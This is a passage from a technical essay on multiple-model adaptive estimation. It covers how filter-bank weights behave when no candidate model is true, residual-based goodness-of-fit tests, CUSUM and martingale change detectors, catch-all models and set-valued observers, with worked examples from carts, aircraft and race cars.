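In the example with a constant $\theta$ and candidates 0, 1 and 2, every filter has $S=1$, so $\Gamma_k = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + (\theta_k - \theta)^2\right)$, where $\theta$ is the true value. Suppose the true value is 5. Each reading $y$ adds $y-1.5$ to the log-odds of $\theta=2$ over $\theta=1$, which is 3.5 on average. Starting from equal weights, two average readings bring the odds to about 1,100 to 1. Yet the residuals of the $\theta=2$ filter average 3, and its normalized squared residual averages 10, when it would average 1 if $\theta$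 were 2.

If $\theta$ were 2, the same log-odds would grow by only 0.5 per reading, and odds of 1,100 to 1 would take 14 readings. The weights approach certainty seven times as fast when the best candidate is wrong by three standard deviations as when it is exactly right, because they depend only on the difference in fit between the candidates, and $\theta=1$ fits even worse than $\theta=2$ when the true value is 5.

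For the same reason, the weights can mislead after $\theta$ changes. If $\theta$ moves from 2 to 5, the weight of $\theta=2$ stays near one, so the weights don't show the change. If $\theta$ moves from 1 to 5, the weight shifts to $\theta=2$, and an operator who trusted it would conclude that $\theta$ had become 2.

A wrong model can be just as hard to notice when the real environment has a different structure from every candidate. Suppose the real value alternates between 0 and 2 from one reading to the next, while all three candidates take it to be constant. The readings average 1, so the model probabilities favour $\theta=1$, although the real value is never 1. The log-odds of $\theta=1$ over each of the other two candidates grow by an average of 0.5 per reading, the same rate as if $\theta=1$ were true.

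| Real plant | Leading candidate | Average growth of its log-odds over the runner-up | Its average normalized squared residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta=2$ | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $\theta=5$ | 2 | 3.5 | 10 |
| $\theta$ alternates between 0 and 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| $\theta=1.5$ | 1 or 2 | 0 | 1.25 |

The weights reflect the third column. The last column shows whether the leading candidate fits the data at all, and using it requires a separate test.

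*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay about agents that are part of the world they have to model, points out that a Bayesian mixture never predicts much worse than any of its members. This holds even when the truth is outside the set. If each of the three candidates starts with a weight of one third, the bank's log-probability for all the data can't fall more than $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, below that of the best candidate. But the guarantee is only relative to the candidates. With $\theta=5$, the best candidate's log-probability is 4.5 lower per reading than an exact model's, and the bank's is lower by about as much.

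The essay also lists what can go wrong when no candidate is true: the probabilities may be miscalibrated, estimates of hidden variables may be bad, and the weights may oscillate forever.

### Switching when nothing has changed

The model probabilities oscillate when candidates tie. If the real $\theta$ is 1.5, the candidates $\theta=1$ and $\theta=2$ have the same $\Gamma$, and the convergence theorem doesn't apply. Each reading still adds $y-1.5$ to the log-odds of $\theta=2$ over $\theta=1$, but this now has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The log-odds therefore follow a random walk, and their typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of readings. One of the two candidates has more than 99% of the weight in about 65% of runs after 100 readings, and in about 96% of runs after 10,000. Chance determines which candidate it is. The log-odds also keep crossing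 zero, so the lead changes repeatedly while the plant stays the same.

A probability floor makes these changes more frequent. With the floor of 0.001 from the previous section, the log-odds stay between -6.9 and 6.9, and a full swing from one candidate to the other takes about 220 readings on average. Each swing in the weights looks like a real change from $\theta=1$ to $\theta=2$. Averaging the candidates' estimates would give the right answer if the weights stayed near one half, but without a floor they spend a shrinking share of the time there.

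Evolutionary biologists met the same problem when they used Bayesian methods to reconstruct family trees of species. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, recall that the first such calculation gave one tree of the great apes a probability of 0.9999 from only 739 positions in the genetic sequence. To explain such figures, they analysed tosses of a fair coin with two equally wrong models, one in which heads has probability 0.4 and one in which it has probability 0.6. One of the two models receives more than 99% of the probability in 73% of datasets after 1,000 tosses, and in 99.1% after a million.

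The probabilities can also mislead for a long time when two wrong models are almost equally good. If the candidates are 0.42 and 0.6, the first is closer to the truth, so its probability must eventually approach 1. But Yang and Zhu found that after 1,000 tosses the worse model had more than 99% of the probability in 14.8% of datasets, and this share falls below 1% only after more than 11,600 tosses. In their words, the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable." *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents similar behaviour in prominent applications in macroeconomics and neuroscience, where one model received almost all the probability although other measures of fit showed no large differences.

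Yang and Zhu add that the worse model gets this strong support only if the two models err in opposite directions. If the candidates for a fair coin are 0.4 and 0.42, both are too low, and the weight settles on the better one without difficulty. The cases $\theta=1.5$ and $\theta=5$ differ in the same way. When the true value lies between two candidates, the weights can be unstable even though both candidates predict fairly well, while a true value outside the candidates' range gives steady weights and bad predictions. An operator who treated unstable weights as the sign of a wrong model would therefore worry in the less serious case.

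When the true value lies between two candidates, it is usually closer to one of them, and the weights can then settle quickly. Hassani and colleagues simulated an inverted pendulum on a cart connected to a second cart by a damper and a spring of unknown stiffness. The stiffness could lie anywhere from 0.5 to 2.5 newtons per metre, and the five filters used values of 0.632, 0.94, 1.27, 1.64 and 2.177. With a true stiffness of 1.05, the weight moved to the 0.94 filter in about two seconds, or 2,000 samples. Hassani and colleagues call this "the correct model", but it is only the closest of the five, and its spring is about 10% too soft.

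The closest candidate is not always the one with the numerically nearest stiffness. Hassani and colleagues calculate that 0.94 is the closest candidate for any true stiffness between 0.797 and 1.118. For a spring of stiffness 1.11, the estimator would therefore select 0.94, although 1.27 is numerically nearer. When they varied the stiffness slowly over a wide range, the weights followed it from one candidate to the next. But a rise from 0.80 to 1.11, nearly 40%, would leave the closest candidate the same, so the weights may not reveal it.

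### A race car with thousands of candidates

Cheap parallel computing has made it possible to fill the gaps between candidates with more models. *LLA-MPC* (AL-Sunni, Almubarak and colleagues, 2025) introduced a controller for racing cars that compares thousands of models of the same car with different tire parameters. At every step, the controller adds up each model's squared one-step prediction errors over a short recent window and plans with the model that has the smallest total. It doesn't compute model probabilities. But if all the candidates predicted residuals of the same size, the model with the smallest total would have the highest average log-likelihood over the window, so this rule also favors the closest candidate, using only recent errors.

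In simulation, larger banks improved driving, as measured by a cost function, and a window of moderate length worked best. AL-Sunni and colleagues reason that a larger bank is more likely to contain a model close to the real car. How much more likely depends on the number of parameters and the width of their ranges. A regular grid of 20,000 models would include only three or four values for each of the eight parameters in their simulations. Extra models also help only inside the chosen ranges, which the designers set to where the true parameters "are expected to lie."

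Liao, AL-Sunni and Dolan (2026), in *LLA-MPC on Embedded Hardware*, tested the method on a small real car with slippery plastic tires. The bank held 5,000 models with different values for the friction and the cornering stiffness of the front and rear tires. Cornering stiffness is the rate at which a tire's sideways force grows as it begins to slip. The window was 60 steps, or 1.5 seconds at the maximum rate of 40 updates a second. The researchers compared this with the same kind of controller using one fixed model, which they had fitted to data from rubber tires at normal speeds.

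The adaptive car completed more than eight laps of a fast course, while the fixed-model car crashed during its third. On a course with changing surfaces and an abrupt step in height that no candidate modelled, the adaptive car completed more than six laps and the fixed-model car only one. The last test was a fast turn on a very slippery floor, with the adaptive car using only its onboard computer and noisy position estimates. It drifted through the turn, while the fixed-model car crashed.

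In that last test, however, the stiffness estimates settled at the bank's lower limits, 175 for the front tires and 150 for the rear. This happens when the real value is lower still, as in the example with $\theta=5$, but it could have other causes. In the tire model that Liao and colleagues used, the force of a fully sliding tire depends on friction but not on stiffness, so a drifting car provides little information about stiffness. Noise in the position estimates or a fault in the model's structure could also push the estimates to the limits. The selection rule can't distinguish these cases, because it only ranks the candidates' errors against each other. The models don't predict how large their errors should be, so there is no $S_k$ to compare with the winning total.

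### Is the closest candidate good enough to act on?

It may matter little that no candidate is true if the closest one usually leads to good actions. A controller only needs a model that is good enough to choose actions, and feedback corrects many of the remaining errors. The adaptive race car, for example, finished its turn with a stiffness estimate that may well have been wrong.

The car result is good evidence that choosing among many imperfect models can be much better than keeping one outdated model. It is weaker evidence that the closest candidate is generally good enough, because the comparison was with a model fitted to different tires. The pendulum simulation can't support the reply at all, because its controller was designed to stabilize the plant at any stiffness in the range, whichever candidate had the weight.

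A more basic difficulty is that which candidate is closest depends on how the agent behaves. Hassani and colleagues stress that their distance between models depends on the controller, because $S_k^*$ does. Suppose the real cart moves the full commanded distance on a level floor. Candidate A assumes the cart covers half of each command. Candidate B gets the commands right but assumes the cart also rolls forward 1 cm per cycle. If the agent commands 1 cm per cycle, A's prediction of each movement is wrong by 0.5 cm and B's by 1 cm, so A is closer. If the agent commands 4 cm per cycle, A's is wrong by 2 cm and B's still by 1 cm, so B is closer.

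An agent that has been moving slowly will therefore have settled on A. If it now has to move the cart 4 cm in one cycle, it will command 8 cm, because A predicts that the cart covers half the commanded distance, and the cart will go twice as far as planned. A was the better predictor for the data the agent had collected, but not for this faster move.

Reinforcement learning researchers call a related problem objective mismatch. Lambert (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, found that the likelihood of a model's one-step predictions does not always correlate with how well an agent performs when it plans with that model. The model has to be accurate enough in the region that matters for the task, and overall accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for that. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues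 that a more accurate general model can produce a worse policy than a less accurate one that focuses on the task. It also notes that small one-step errors compound when an agent plans many steps ahead. Since $\Gamma$ measures one-step prediction, a filter bank's ranking has the same limitation.

Economists have analysed how an agent behaves in the long run when it learns from the results of its own actions but none of its models is true. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give the example of a monopolist who can charge a price of 2 or 10. True average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price earns 68 and the high price 20. The monopolist believes that sales fall along a straight line as the price rises, but considers only lines that are less steep than the true one. While the price is 2, the best-fitting line correctly predicts average sales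 of 34, but it also predicts sales of 10 at the high price, which would earn 100, so the monopolist raises the price. At the high price, the best-fitting lines again predict average sales exactly, and all of them imply that the low price would earn more.

So no single price is stable. In the only equilibrium, the monopolist charges the low price 35 times out of 36. This loses only about 2% of the possible revenue, so a wrong model needn't be expensive. But a model that predicted perfectly at the current price made wrong predictions about the other price.

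Another of their examples shows that the kind of error can matter more than its presence. A worker pays a progressive tax, whose rate rises with income, and must decide how hard to work. If the worker assumes that all income is taxed at the same average rate, the best-fitting model underestimates the tax on additional income, and the worker works too hard. If the worker instead fits a straight line with a free intercept, the model is still wrong about the tax schedule. Under the example's assumptions, however, the line's slope equals the true expected tax on additional income at the effort chosen. The worker chooses the right effort because the decision depends only on that feature of the schedule.

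## Testing whether the best candidate fits the data at all

A wrong model can be good enough to act on, as the taxed worker's straight line was. To judge whether it is, an engineer has to compare the leading candidate's errors with the errors it would make if it were true. The model probabilities can't replace this test of absolute fit, because they measure only how well the candidates fit relative to one another. If an observation lowers every candidate's likelihood by the same factor, that factor cancels when Bayes' rule divides by the total, and the probabilities stay the same.

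Suppose the bank with candidates $\theta=0$, 1 and 2 also receives thermometer readings, and all three candidates predict 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 1. If the thermometer reads 30, each likelihood is $e^{-50}$ times what it would have been at 20 degrees. The weights are the same in both cases, even though a reading of 30 is 10 standard deviations from what every candidate predicted.

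A test of absolute fit therefore has to use the residuals, or the likelihoods before the division. Errors in the state estimates would be more direct evidence, but *Goodness of Fit Tests for Sequential Orbit Determination* points out that they are available only in simulation, because with real data nobody knows the true state.

### Four tests on the residuals

Let $z_t = r_t/\sqrt{S_t}$ be the leading candidate's residual in units of its predicted standard deviation. If the candidate is a correct linear Gaussian model, the $z_t$ are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. Each test below checks a different consequence of this.

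The mean test checks for bias. It adds up $n$ residuals and rescales the sum:

$$Z_n = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} z_t.$$

If the model is correct, $Z_n$ has mean 0 and variance 1, so it exceeds 2.33 only 1% of the time. *Model-Based Detection of Anomalous Events in Submarine Cables* (2026) applies this kind of test to a sliding window of Kalman residuals to find persistent disturbances of a seabed cable.

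The chi-square test checks the size of the errors, whatever their sign:

$$X_n = \sum_{t=1}^{n} z_t^2.$$

If the model is correct, the sum follows a chi-square distribution with $n$ degrees of freedom, so its mean is $n$. With $m$ sensors, each term becomes $r_t^\top S_t^{-1} r_t$ and the sum has $nm$ degrees of freedom.

If the true $\theta$ is 5 and the bank has converged on $\theta=2$, the normalized squared residual averages 10. Over ten readings the expected sum is 100, whereas under a correct model the sum would exceed 23.2 only 1% of the time. Two readings are usually enough to detect the misfit, since the expected sum is 20 and the 1% threshold is 9.2. The weight on $\theta=2$ also took only two readings to get close to 1.

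The chi-square test is much weaker than the mean test at detecting small errors. If the true $\theta$ is 2.5, the residuals average 0.5 and the normalized squared residual averages 1.25. The mean test, one-sided with a 1% false-alarm rate, has an even chance of detecting this after 22 readings. The chi-square test needs about 200 (the usual normal approximation gives 173). Squaring discards the residuals' sign, which is the most useful evidence here, and the error adds only 0.25 to the average of a term whose standard deviation is about 1.4.

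But the mean test can't detect errors that cancel. For example, when the real value alternates between 0 and 2, the bank settles on $\theta=1$ and the residuals average zero. The chi-square test has a 50% chance of detecting this after about 18 readings, because the normalized squared residual averages 2.

The whiteness test checks whether earlier residuals help to predict later ones. It estimates the correlation between residuals $k$ steps apart,

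$$\hat\rho_k = \frac{\sum_{t=k+1}^{n} z_t z_{t-k}}{\sum_{t=1}^{n} z_t^2},$$

which for a correct model scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt n$. The Ljung-Box version combines the first $H$ lags into one number, $n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{H}\hat\rho_k^2/(n-k)$, and compares it with a chi-square distribution with $H$ degrees of freedom.

In the alternating example, $\rho_1$ is −0.5, and a two-sided 1% test has an even chance of detecting this correlation after about 27 readings. The test needs more readings than the chi-square test, but it doesn't depend on the predicted variance being right. If the candidates had assumed a noise variance of 2, the normalized squared residual would average exactly 1 and the mean residual would still be zero, so only the correlation would show that the model was wrong.

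The generalized likelihood ratio test is for a change of unknown size at an unknown time. If the residuals shift by an amount $\mu$ from step $k$ onwards, the log-likelihood rises by $\mu\sum_{t=k}^{n} z_t - \tfrac12(n-k+1)\mu^2$ compared with no shift. The test inserts the best-fitting $\mu$, which is the average residual since step $k$, and then searches for the best $k$:

$$G_n = \max_{k}\; \frac{\left(\sum_{t=k}^{n} z_t\right)^2}{2(n-k+1)}.$$

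With a single starting time, this statistic is half the square of the mean test statistic. Searching over many starting times makes a large value more likely to occur by chance, so the threshold has to be higher, but the test also estimates when the change happened and how large it was. If $\theta$ moves from 2 to 5, the estimated shift will be close to 3. Adding it to the old value gives an estimate of the new value, even though no candidate has that value.

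All four tests assume that the candidate wasn't selected using the same readings it is tested on. The best of many candidates will fit the readings used to select it somewhat too well, so it is better to select on earlier readings and test on later ones.

### What modelling errors do to the residuals

In a filter that tracks a state, a modeling error rarely shifts the residuals by a constant. Hanlon (1996), in *Practical Implementation of Multiple Model Adaptive Estimation*, worked out what happens when a filter has the wrong transition, input or output matrix ($a$, $b$ and $c$ in the single-number notation). Hanlon and Maybeck (2000), in *Characterization of Kalman filter residuals in the presence of mismodeling*, presented the analysis for the filters in a multiple-model bank.

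Given all the earlier observations, a filter's prediction is a fixed number. The only thing still random in the residual is the new observation, and every filter in the bank receives the same one. The spread of the residual around its mean, given the past, is therefore the same for all of them, however wrong their matrices are. The modelling error appears in the mean. If only $b$ is wrong, and $\Delta b$ is the true value minus the assumed one, the mean residual is $c\,\varepsilon_t$, where

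$$\varepsilon_t = a(1-Kc)\,\varepsilon_{t-1} + \Delta b\,u_{t-1}.$$

For the cart on oil, $\Delta b$ is −0.5, the command is 4 cm and the gain is one half. These values give the −2, −3 and −3.5 cm found earlier. The normalized squared residual still rises to 5 because it includes the square of the shift.

Hanlon checked the formulas in simulations of a small unmanned research aircraft with nine measured quantities. An actuator failed one second into an eight-second flight, while the filter being tested assumed that everything worked. When an elevator failed, its commands appeared clearly in the residuals for pitch rate and pitch angle and slightly in those for forward speed and angle of attack, but not in roll or yaw. A failed aileron mostly affected the roll residuals. After Hanlon subtracted the calculated mean, the standard deviations of the residuals closely matched the calculated ones.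 For pitch rate in the elevator case, the calculated value was 0.0355 and the simulated values were 0.0354 and 0.0360.

The residuals can therefore indicate which part has failed, as well as whether any part has. In these simulations, the aircraft constantly moved its control surfaces in a small sinusoidal pattern, and a failure produced a wave of the same frequency in the residual. In one example, the residual's power at that frequency was about 40 with a failed elevator and about 1 without. A bank that used this power instead of the raw residuals identified failures better when the movements were extremely small.

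The generalized likelihood ratio test can use such patterns too, by replacing the constant shift with the expected pattern $s_t$. The statistic becomes $(\sum s_t z_t)^2/(2\sum s_t^2)$. This is practical for small parameter changes because, as *Input design for maximizing statistical detection of parametric faults* (2026) explains, the fault adds a term to the residual whose pattern depends on the past commands but not on the size of the fault. An engineer can therefore compute the pattern without knowing how slippery the floor is, although a cart that receives no commands produces no pattern.

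Hanlon's results hold for a linear plant with known noise variances, and the patterns have to come from a list of possible failures. An unlisted change may or may not resemble a listed failure, so testing for particular patterns can't replace the general tests.

### An alarm does not identify its cause

When the noise variances are also uncertain, a chi-square alarm could have several causes. A Jet Propulsion Laboratory report, *Modeling Errors in Kalman Filters*, treats wrong dynamics and wrong noise statistics together, since both can make a filter's actual error variance differ from the one it computes. The table compares some possible changes for the cart, whose filter keeps its old settings throughout.

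| Change | Mean residual (cm) | Average normalized squared residual | Correlation of successive residuals, around their mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Oil, command always 4 cm | −4 | 5 | 0 |
| Measurement noise variance rises from 2 to 14 | 0 | 5 | −0.20 |
| Oil, commands of +4 or −4 cm at random | 0 | 2.33 | 0.29 |
| Process noise variance rises from 1 to 5 | 0 | 2.33 | 0.29 |

When the cart receives a steady command, oil on the floor and a noisy sensor cause the same chi-square alarm, but the mean test separates them. If the cart moves back and forth at random, oil produces residuals with the same mean, average size and correlation over time as a bumpier floor that adds process noise, so the mean, chi-square and whiteness tests can't reliably distinguish the two. An engineer can still do so by comparing the residuals with the commands. The correlation between a residual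 and the preceding command is zero on the bumpy floor but −0.65 on oil, because the cart falls short in whichever direction it was told to go.

The ambiguity matters because the two causes need different remedies. If the sensor has become noisier, the engineer should raise the assumed noise variance, which stops the alarms. Raising it also stops the alarms if the dynamics have changed, but then the agent keeps a wrong model and loses the evidence against it. In the example with $\theta$, suppose the engineer sets the noise variance to 4 when it is really 1. If $\theta$ then moves from 2 to 3.73, the average squared residual rises from 1 to 4, and the normalized squared residual averages 1, as it would if the model were correct. The inflated variance also means that the mean test needs 87 readings instead of 22 to detect a move from 2 to 2.5.

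A chi-square test that also checks for unusually small sums would detect too large a variance, because the normalized squared residual averages only 0.25 before $\theta$ moves. But designers who add noise on purpose have to ignore that result. Hanlon describes this tuning as a way to prevent momentary wrong decisions in a bank, and warns that finding the right amount of noise takes extensive simulation. A filter that estimates its noise variances from its own recent residuals can cause the same problem without anyone intending it, because the estimates gradually absorb a lasting change in the dynamics.

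### Why a deployed agent can't simply repeat the test

A 1% false-alarm rate applies to one test on a fixed amount of data. A robot that ran a fresh 1% test every minute would average 14 false alarms a day. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, gives the example of checking a model daily at the 5% level, which would produce about 18 false alarms a year if the tests were independent. Repeating one test on a growing record doesn't help, because the mean statistic $Z_n$ fluctuates as $n$ grows and will eventually exceed any fixed threshold even if the model is exactly right. *Sequential Structure-Sensitive Residual Diagnostics for PDE Inverse Problems* (2026) states that a p-value is valid only at a sample size chosen in advance.

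Testing separate blocks of data delays detection. If a block of $M$ readings is just long enough to reveal a failure, and the failure happens partway through a block, the test may not detect it until the end of the next block. Hanlon puts the worst-case delay at $2M-1$ readings.

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, avoids fixed blocks. To detect an upward shift, it keeps a running score

$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + z_t - \kappa)$$

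and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold $h$. A second score using $-z_t$ covers downward shifts. The constant $\kappa$, called the slack, makes the score drift down while the model is right. Its usual value is half the smallest shift that the designer wants to detect. Because the score can't fall below zero, a long period of good predictions doesn't delay a later alarm. The probability floor does the same for a filter bank's weights.

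Designers describe a CUSUM by its average run length, the mean number of readings before an alarm. This should be long when nothing has changed and short after a change. For a shift of 0.5, as when $\theta$ moves from 2 to 2.5, the slack is 0.25. With a threshold of $h=8$, a one-sided CUSUM takes about 29 readings to detect the shift and raises a false alarm about every 740 readings. Doubling the threshold to $h=16$ increases the detection delay to about 61 readings and the gap between false alarms to about 43,000. At ten readings a second, that means a false alarm every 71 minutes rather than every 74 seconds.

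The slack also lets the designer tolerate small errors. No model of a real warehouse is exactly right, and with enough data the mean test will reject any biased model, however small the bias. If the true $\theta$ is 2.05, the test has an even chance of rejecting the model by about 2,200 readings, although the error may not matter for any action. The CUSUM with $h=16$ still averages about 12,000 readings between alarms. It is less sensitive to such errors because its null case is in effect "no shift worth acting on", and the designer has to decide which shifts are worth acting on for the task.

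### Martingale tests

A CUSUM limits how often false alarms occur, but if it runs long enough there will be one. Martingale tests can limit the probability that a false alarm ever happens. They work like a series of bets against the model. At each step, the monitor multiplies its wealth by a non-negative number $e_t$, called an e-value, whose average is at most 1 if the model is right. Starting from a wealth of 1, Ville's inequality then says that

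$$\Pr(\text{wealth ever reaches } 1/\alpha) \le \alpha.$$

An alarm that goes off when the wealth reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off if the model is correct, no matter how often an operator checks.

In the running example, a suitable bet on an upward shift of 0.5 is the likelihood ratio $e_t = \exp(0.5z_t - 0.125)$. If $\theta$ is 2.5 from the start, the logarithm of the wealth grows by 0.125 per reading on average and reaches $\ln 100$ after about 37 readings. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives the general rule that the expected detection time is about $\log(1/\alpha)$ divided by the Kullback-Leibler divergence per observation.

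The same work warns that evidence stops accumulating if the drift is in an unanticipated direction. If $\theta$ is 1.5, this bet loses wealth faster than it would if the model were right. One remedy is to split the initial wealth between bets on upward and downward shifts, which raises the number of readings needed from 37 to about 42. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) notes that an average of e-values is a valid e-value even when the e-values are dependent, so a monitor can combine several tests without correcting for the number of tests.

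The timing of the change is a harder problem. While $\theta=2$ is true, the wealth shrinks by a factor of $e^{-0.125}$ per typical reading. After 1,000 readings it is about $e^{-125}$, and recovering takes another 1,000, just as in a static filter bank. Farran solves this by reserving part of the initial wealth for a bet that starts at every possible time $\tau$, in the proportion $1/(\tau(\tau+1))$. The total follows a simple recursion,

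$$M_t = e_t\left(M_{t-1} + \frac{1}{t(t+1)}\right).$$

For a change after 1,000 readings, this reduces the delay from more than 1,000 readings to about 150. That is still slower than the CUSUM's 61 because the guarantee has no time limit.

Farran's own monitor requires no assumption about how the residuals are distributed. It converts each observation into its position within the predicted distribution, ranks this among the earlier ones, and uses a betting test to check whether the ranks are uneven. It therefore detects changes in the quality of the predictions but, by design, does not flag a model that has been equally bad from the start. To detect a model that was already wrong at deployment, an engineer needs to test the observations against the model's predicted probabilities. *Martingale Tests for Model Misspecification in Bayesian Sequence Prediction* (Ng and Ciletti, 2026) proposes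 martingales for both kinds of test, to audit a Bayesian predictor while it runs.

### Using several monitors to find the cause

Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, ran several martingales at once to find out what had changed. They tested this mainly on a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a runway. One martingale tracked the camera images and another tracked the aircraft's sideways and heading errors. They expected a degraded camera to change mainly the images, and a new airport to change the path as well.

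The monitors used a method from *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022). A neural network tries to distinguish newer samples from older ones, which it can do no better than by chance if nothing has changed. After $n$ guesses, of which $C_n$ were correct, the martingale is

$$M_n = \frac{e^{C_n}}{\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 e\right)^n}.$$

A correct guess multiplies the monitor's running score by about 1.46 and a wrong one by 0.54, so reaching the alarm level of 100 takes at least 13 guesses. The monitors raised the alarm after an average of 15 samples for a degraded camera and 22 for a new airport. An older martingale method took 38 and 63 samples, respectively. Neither method raised a false alarm in 100 trials.

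Knowing the cause of the error mattered because the remedy matched to it reduced the error much more than the other remedy did. The degraded camera raised the mean squared error of the aircraft's position and heading estimates from 0.17 to 0.885. Replacing the camera reduced it to 0.175, while retraining reduced it only to 0.428. At the new airport, retraining reduced the error from 0.771 to 0.225, while replacing the camera reduced it only to 0.759.

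The diagnosis depended on which alarm came first, because most shifts eventually triggered more than one. When Hindy and colleagues added a third monitor for changes in brightness, it responded first to such changes in 89% of trials. In the other 11%, the monitor for camera faults responded first, and an operator would have replaced a working camera. A change that has no monitor could be misdiagnosed in the same way.

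These monitors also don't use prediction errors, so an unfamiliar runway can trigger them even if the aircraft's model predicts perfectly well there.

### When the guarantee fails

Rank-based martingales need exchangeable data, meaning that every order of the observations is equally probable. Hindy and colleagues treated each trip down the runway as one sample, which makes exchangeability plausible. It is less plausible for successive residuals within a trip. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested a rank-based martingale monitor on Kalman filters that corrected pretrained models' forecasts of weather, electricity, traffic and similar data. In two-thirds of the runs, the monitor's score was the filter's normalized squared residual. The other third used a different learner.

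At the 5% level, about 7 of the 135 runs on uncontaminated data should have raised an alarm, but all 135 did. Some of these alarms may have been correct, since real weather and traffic do change. But Han and Qu also ran the whole system on artificial data without any drift, and it raised alarms in all 60 runs. When they gave the monitor independent random scores instead, it raised alarms in at most 1 of 60 runs. The monitor itself was therefore working, but the scores from the adapting filter violated its assumption.

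Part of the dependence seen on the real data came from the task itself, because each forecast covered 96 steps and successive forecasts therefore shared 95 of their targets. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) notes that for forecasts more than one step ahead, multiplying the e-values no longer gives a valid test. An agent that checks its long-range plans at every step would have the same problem, which is a good reason to monitor one-step predictions. Han and Qu also tried a different detector, a CUSUM built from e-values, but it too raised alarms in all 135 runs.

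The alarms did harm because the system acted on them. Each one made the filter assume more process noise and partly reset its error covariance so it would adapt faster to the supposed change. During one disturbance in the weather data, this raised the peak error to 12 times that of the same filter without a monitor, and the filter diverged with two of the three forecasting models. A much simpler safeguard, which limited how far a single surprising observation could move the estimate, reduced the damage from isolated bad readings about tenfold and needed no guarantee about false alarms.

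## Rejecting every candidate and changing the candidate set

The tests of fit run alongside the filter bank and do not change its weights. An engineer can also build rejection into the bank, so that it can output "none of these". The simplest way is to add a catch-all model, a deliberately vague candidate meant to receive the most weight when every specific candidate predicts badly.

In the example with candidates $\theta=0$, 1 and 2, suppose the catch-all predicts a reading of 2 with a variance of 10, while the other filters assume a variance of 1. If $r$ is the distance of a reading from 2, that reading changes the log-odds of the catch-all over $\theta=2$ by

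$$\tfrac12 r^2 - \tfrac{1}{20}r^2 - \tfrac12\ln 10 = 0.45\,r^2 - 1.15.$$

If the true $\theta$ is 5, $r^2$ averages 10 and the catch-all gains 3.35 per reading. Even if it starts with a weight of 0.01, two average readings put it well ahead. If the true $\theta$ is 2, $r^2$ averages 1 and the catch-all loses 0.70 per reading.

This works only if the bank uses the factor $\beta_k$ and a probability floor, both described earlier. Without $\beta_k$, the vaguest candidate always gains weight. If $\theta$ moves to 5 after 1,000 readings at 2, the catch-all takes about 210 readings to become the most probable candidate without a floor, but only two or three with a floor of 0.001.

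### Who chooses the width of the catch-all?

The catch-all beats $\theta=2$ only if $r^2$ averages more than 2.56, which requires the true value to be more than about 1.25 away from 2. If $\theta$ moves to 3, the predictions of the $\theta=2$ filter are off by a full standard deviation, but the catch-all still loses to it by 0.25 per reading. The mean test has an even chance of detecting an error of that size after six readings. The catch-all also misses the plant that alternates between 0 and 2, where it loses to $\theta=1$ by 0.30 per reading.

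A different variance changes which errors the catch-all can detect.

| Variance of the catch-all | Smallest error at which it beats $\theta=2$ | Change in its log-odds per reading if $\theta=2$ | Change if $\theta=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.10 | +2.15 |
| 10 | 1.25 | −0.70 | +3.35 |
| 100 | 1.91 | −1.81 | +2.65 |

The narrowest catch-all detects the smallest errors, but it loses weight slowly when $\theta=2$ is right. For any error, the best variance is the average squared distance of the readings from the prediction. That is 10 if $\theta=5$, so the example makes the catch-all look better than it usually would. A designer who doesn't know how large the error will be can include several catch-alls with different variances, and the weight will shift toward the one that best fits the readings.

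In choosing the catch-all's variance, the designer decides how large an error has to be before it matters. Choosing a CUSUM's slack requires the same decision, but there the designer specifies the size of the shift directly. Someone who picks a catch-all variance of 10 because it seems suitably vague may not realize that the bank will tolerate an error of 1.2 standard deviations indefinitely.

The problem gets worse with more sensors. Suppose the catch-all widens the prediction for every sensor, and one sensor's readings are off by three standard deviations while the others are fine. The catch-all gains 3.35 per step from the bad sensor and loses 0.70 for each good one, so it loses overall with six or more sensors. A robot with dozens of sensors would need a separate catch-all for each group of sensors.

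We also learn little about the cause when the catch-all wins. For example, it would gain 0.65 per reading if $\theta$ stayed at 2 and the noise variance rose to 4. Its forecast, a reading of 2 give or take 3, is useless for planning.

### Refuting a model with bounds

No reading is impossible under a Gaussian model, so data can make a catch-all more probable than the Gaussian candidates but can't rule them out. Rosa and Silvestre (2013), in *Multiple-model adaptive control using set-valued observers*, use bounds instead of probabilities. They assume that every disturbance and sensor error stays within a stated limit. For each model, a set-valued observer tracks all the states the plant could be in. At each step, it carries the previous set forward through the model, allowing for every permitted disturbance, and keeps only the states that agree with the new reading to within the sensor's limit.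 If no states remain, no permitted disturbances and sensor errors could have produced the data under that model, which refutes it.

Suppose the cart starts at the zero mark, disturbances stay within 1 cm per cycle, and sensor errors stay within 2 cm. The command is to move 4 cm per cycle, but the floor is oily and the cart moves only 2 cm. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the readings happen to be exact. The table shows the results for the observer that uses the dry-floor model.

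| Cycle | Positions the model allows (cm) | Reading (cm) | Positions the reading allows (cm) | Positions left (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 5 | 2 | 0 to 4 | 3 to 4 |
| 2 | 6 to 9 | 4 | 2 to 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 to 11 | 6 | 4 to 8 | none |

The data refute the dry-floor model on the third cycle. An observer using the oily-floor model would still consider every position from 4 to 8 cm possible.

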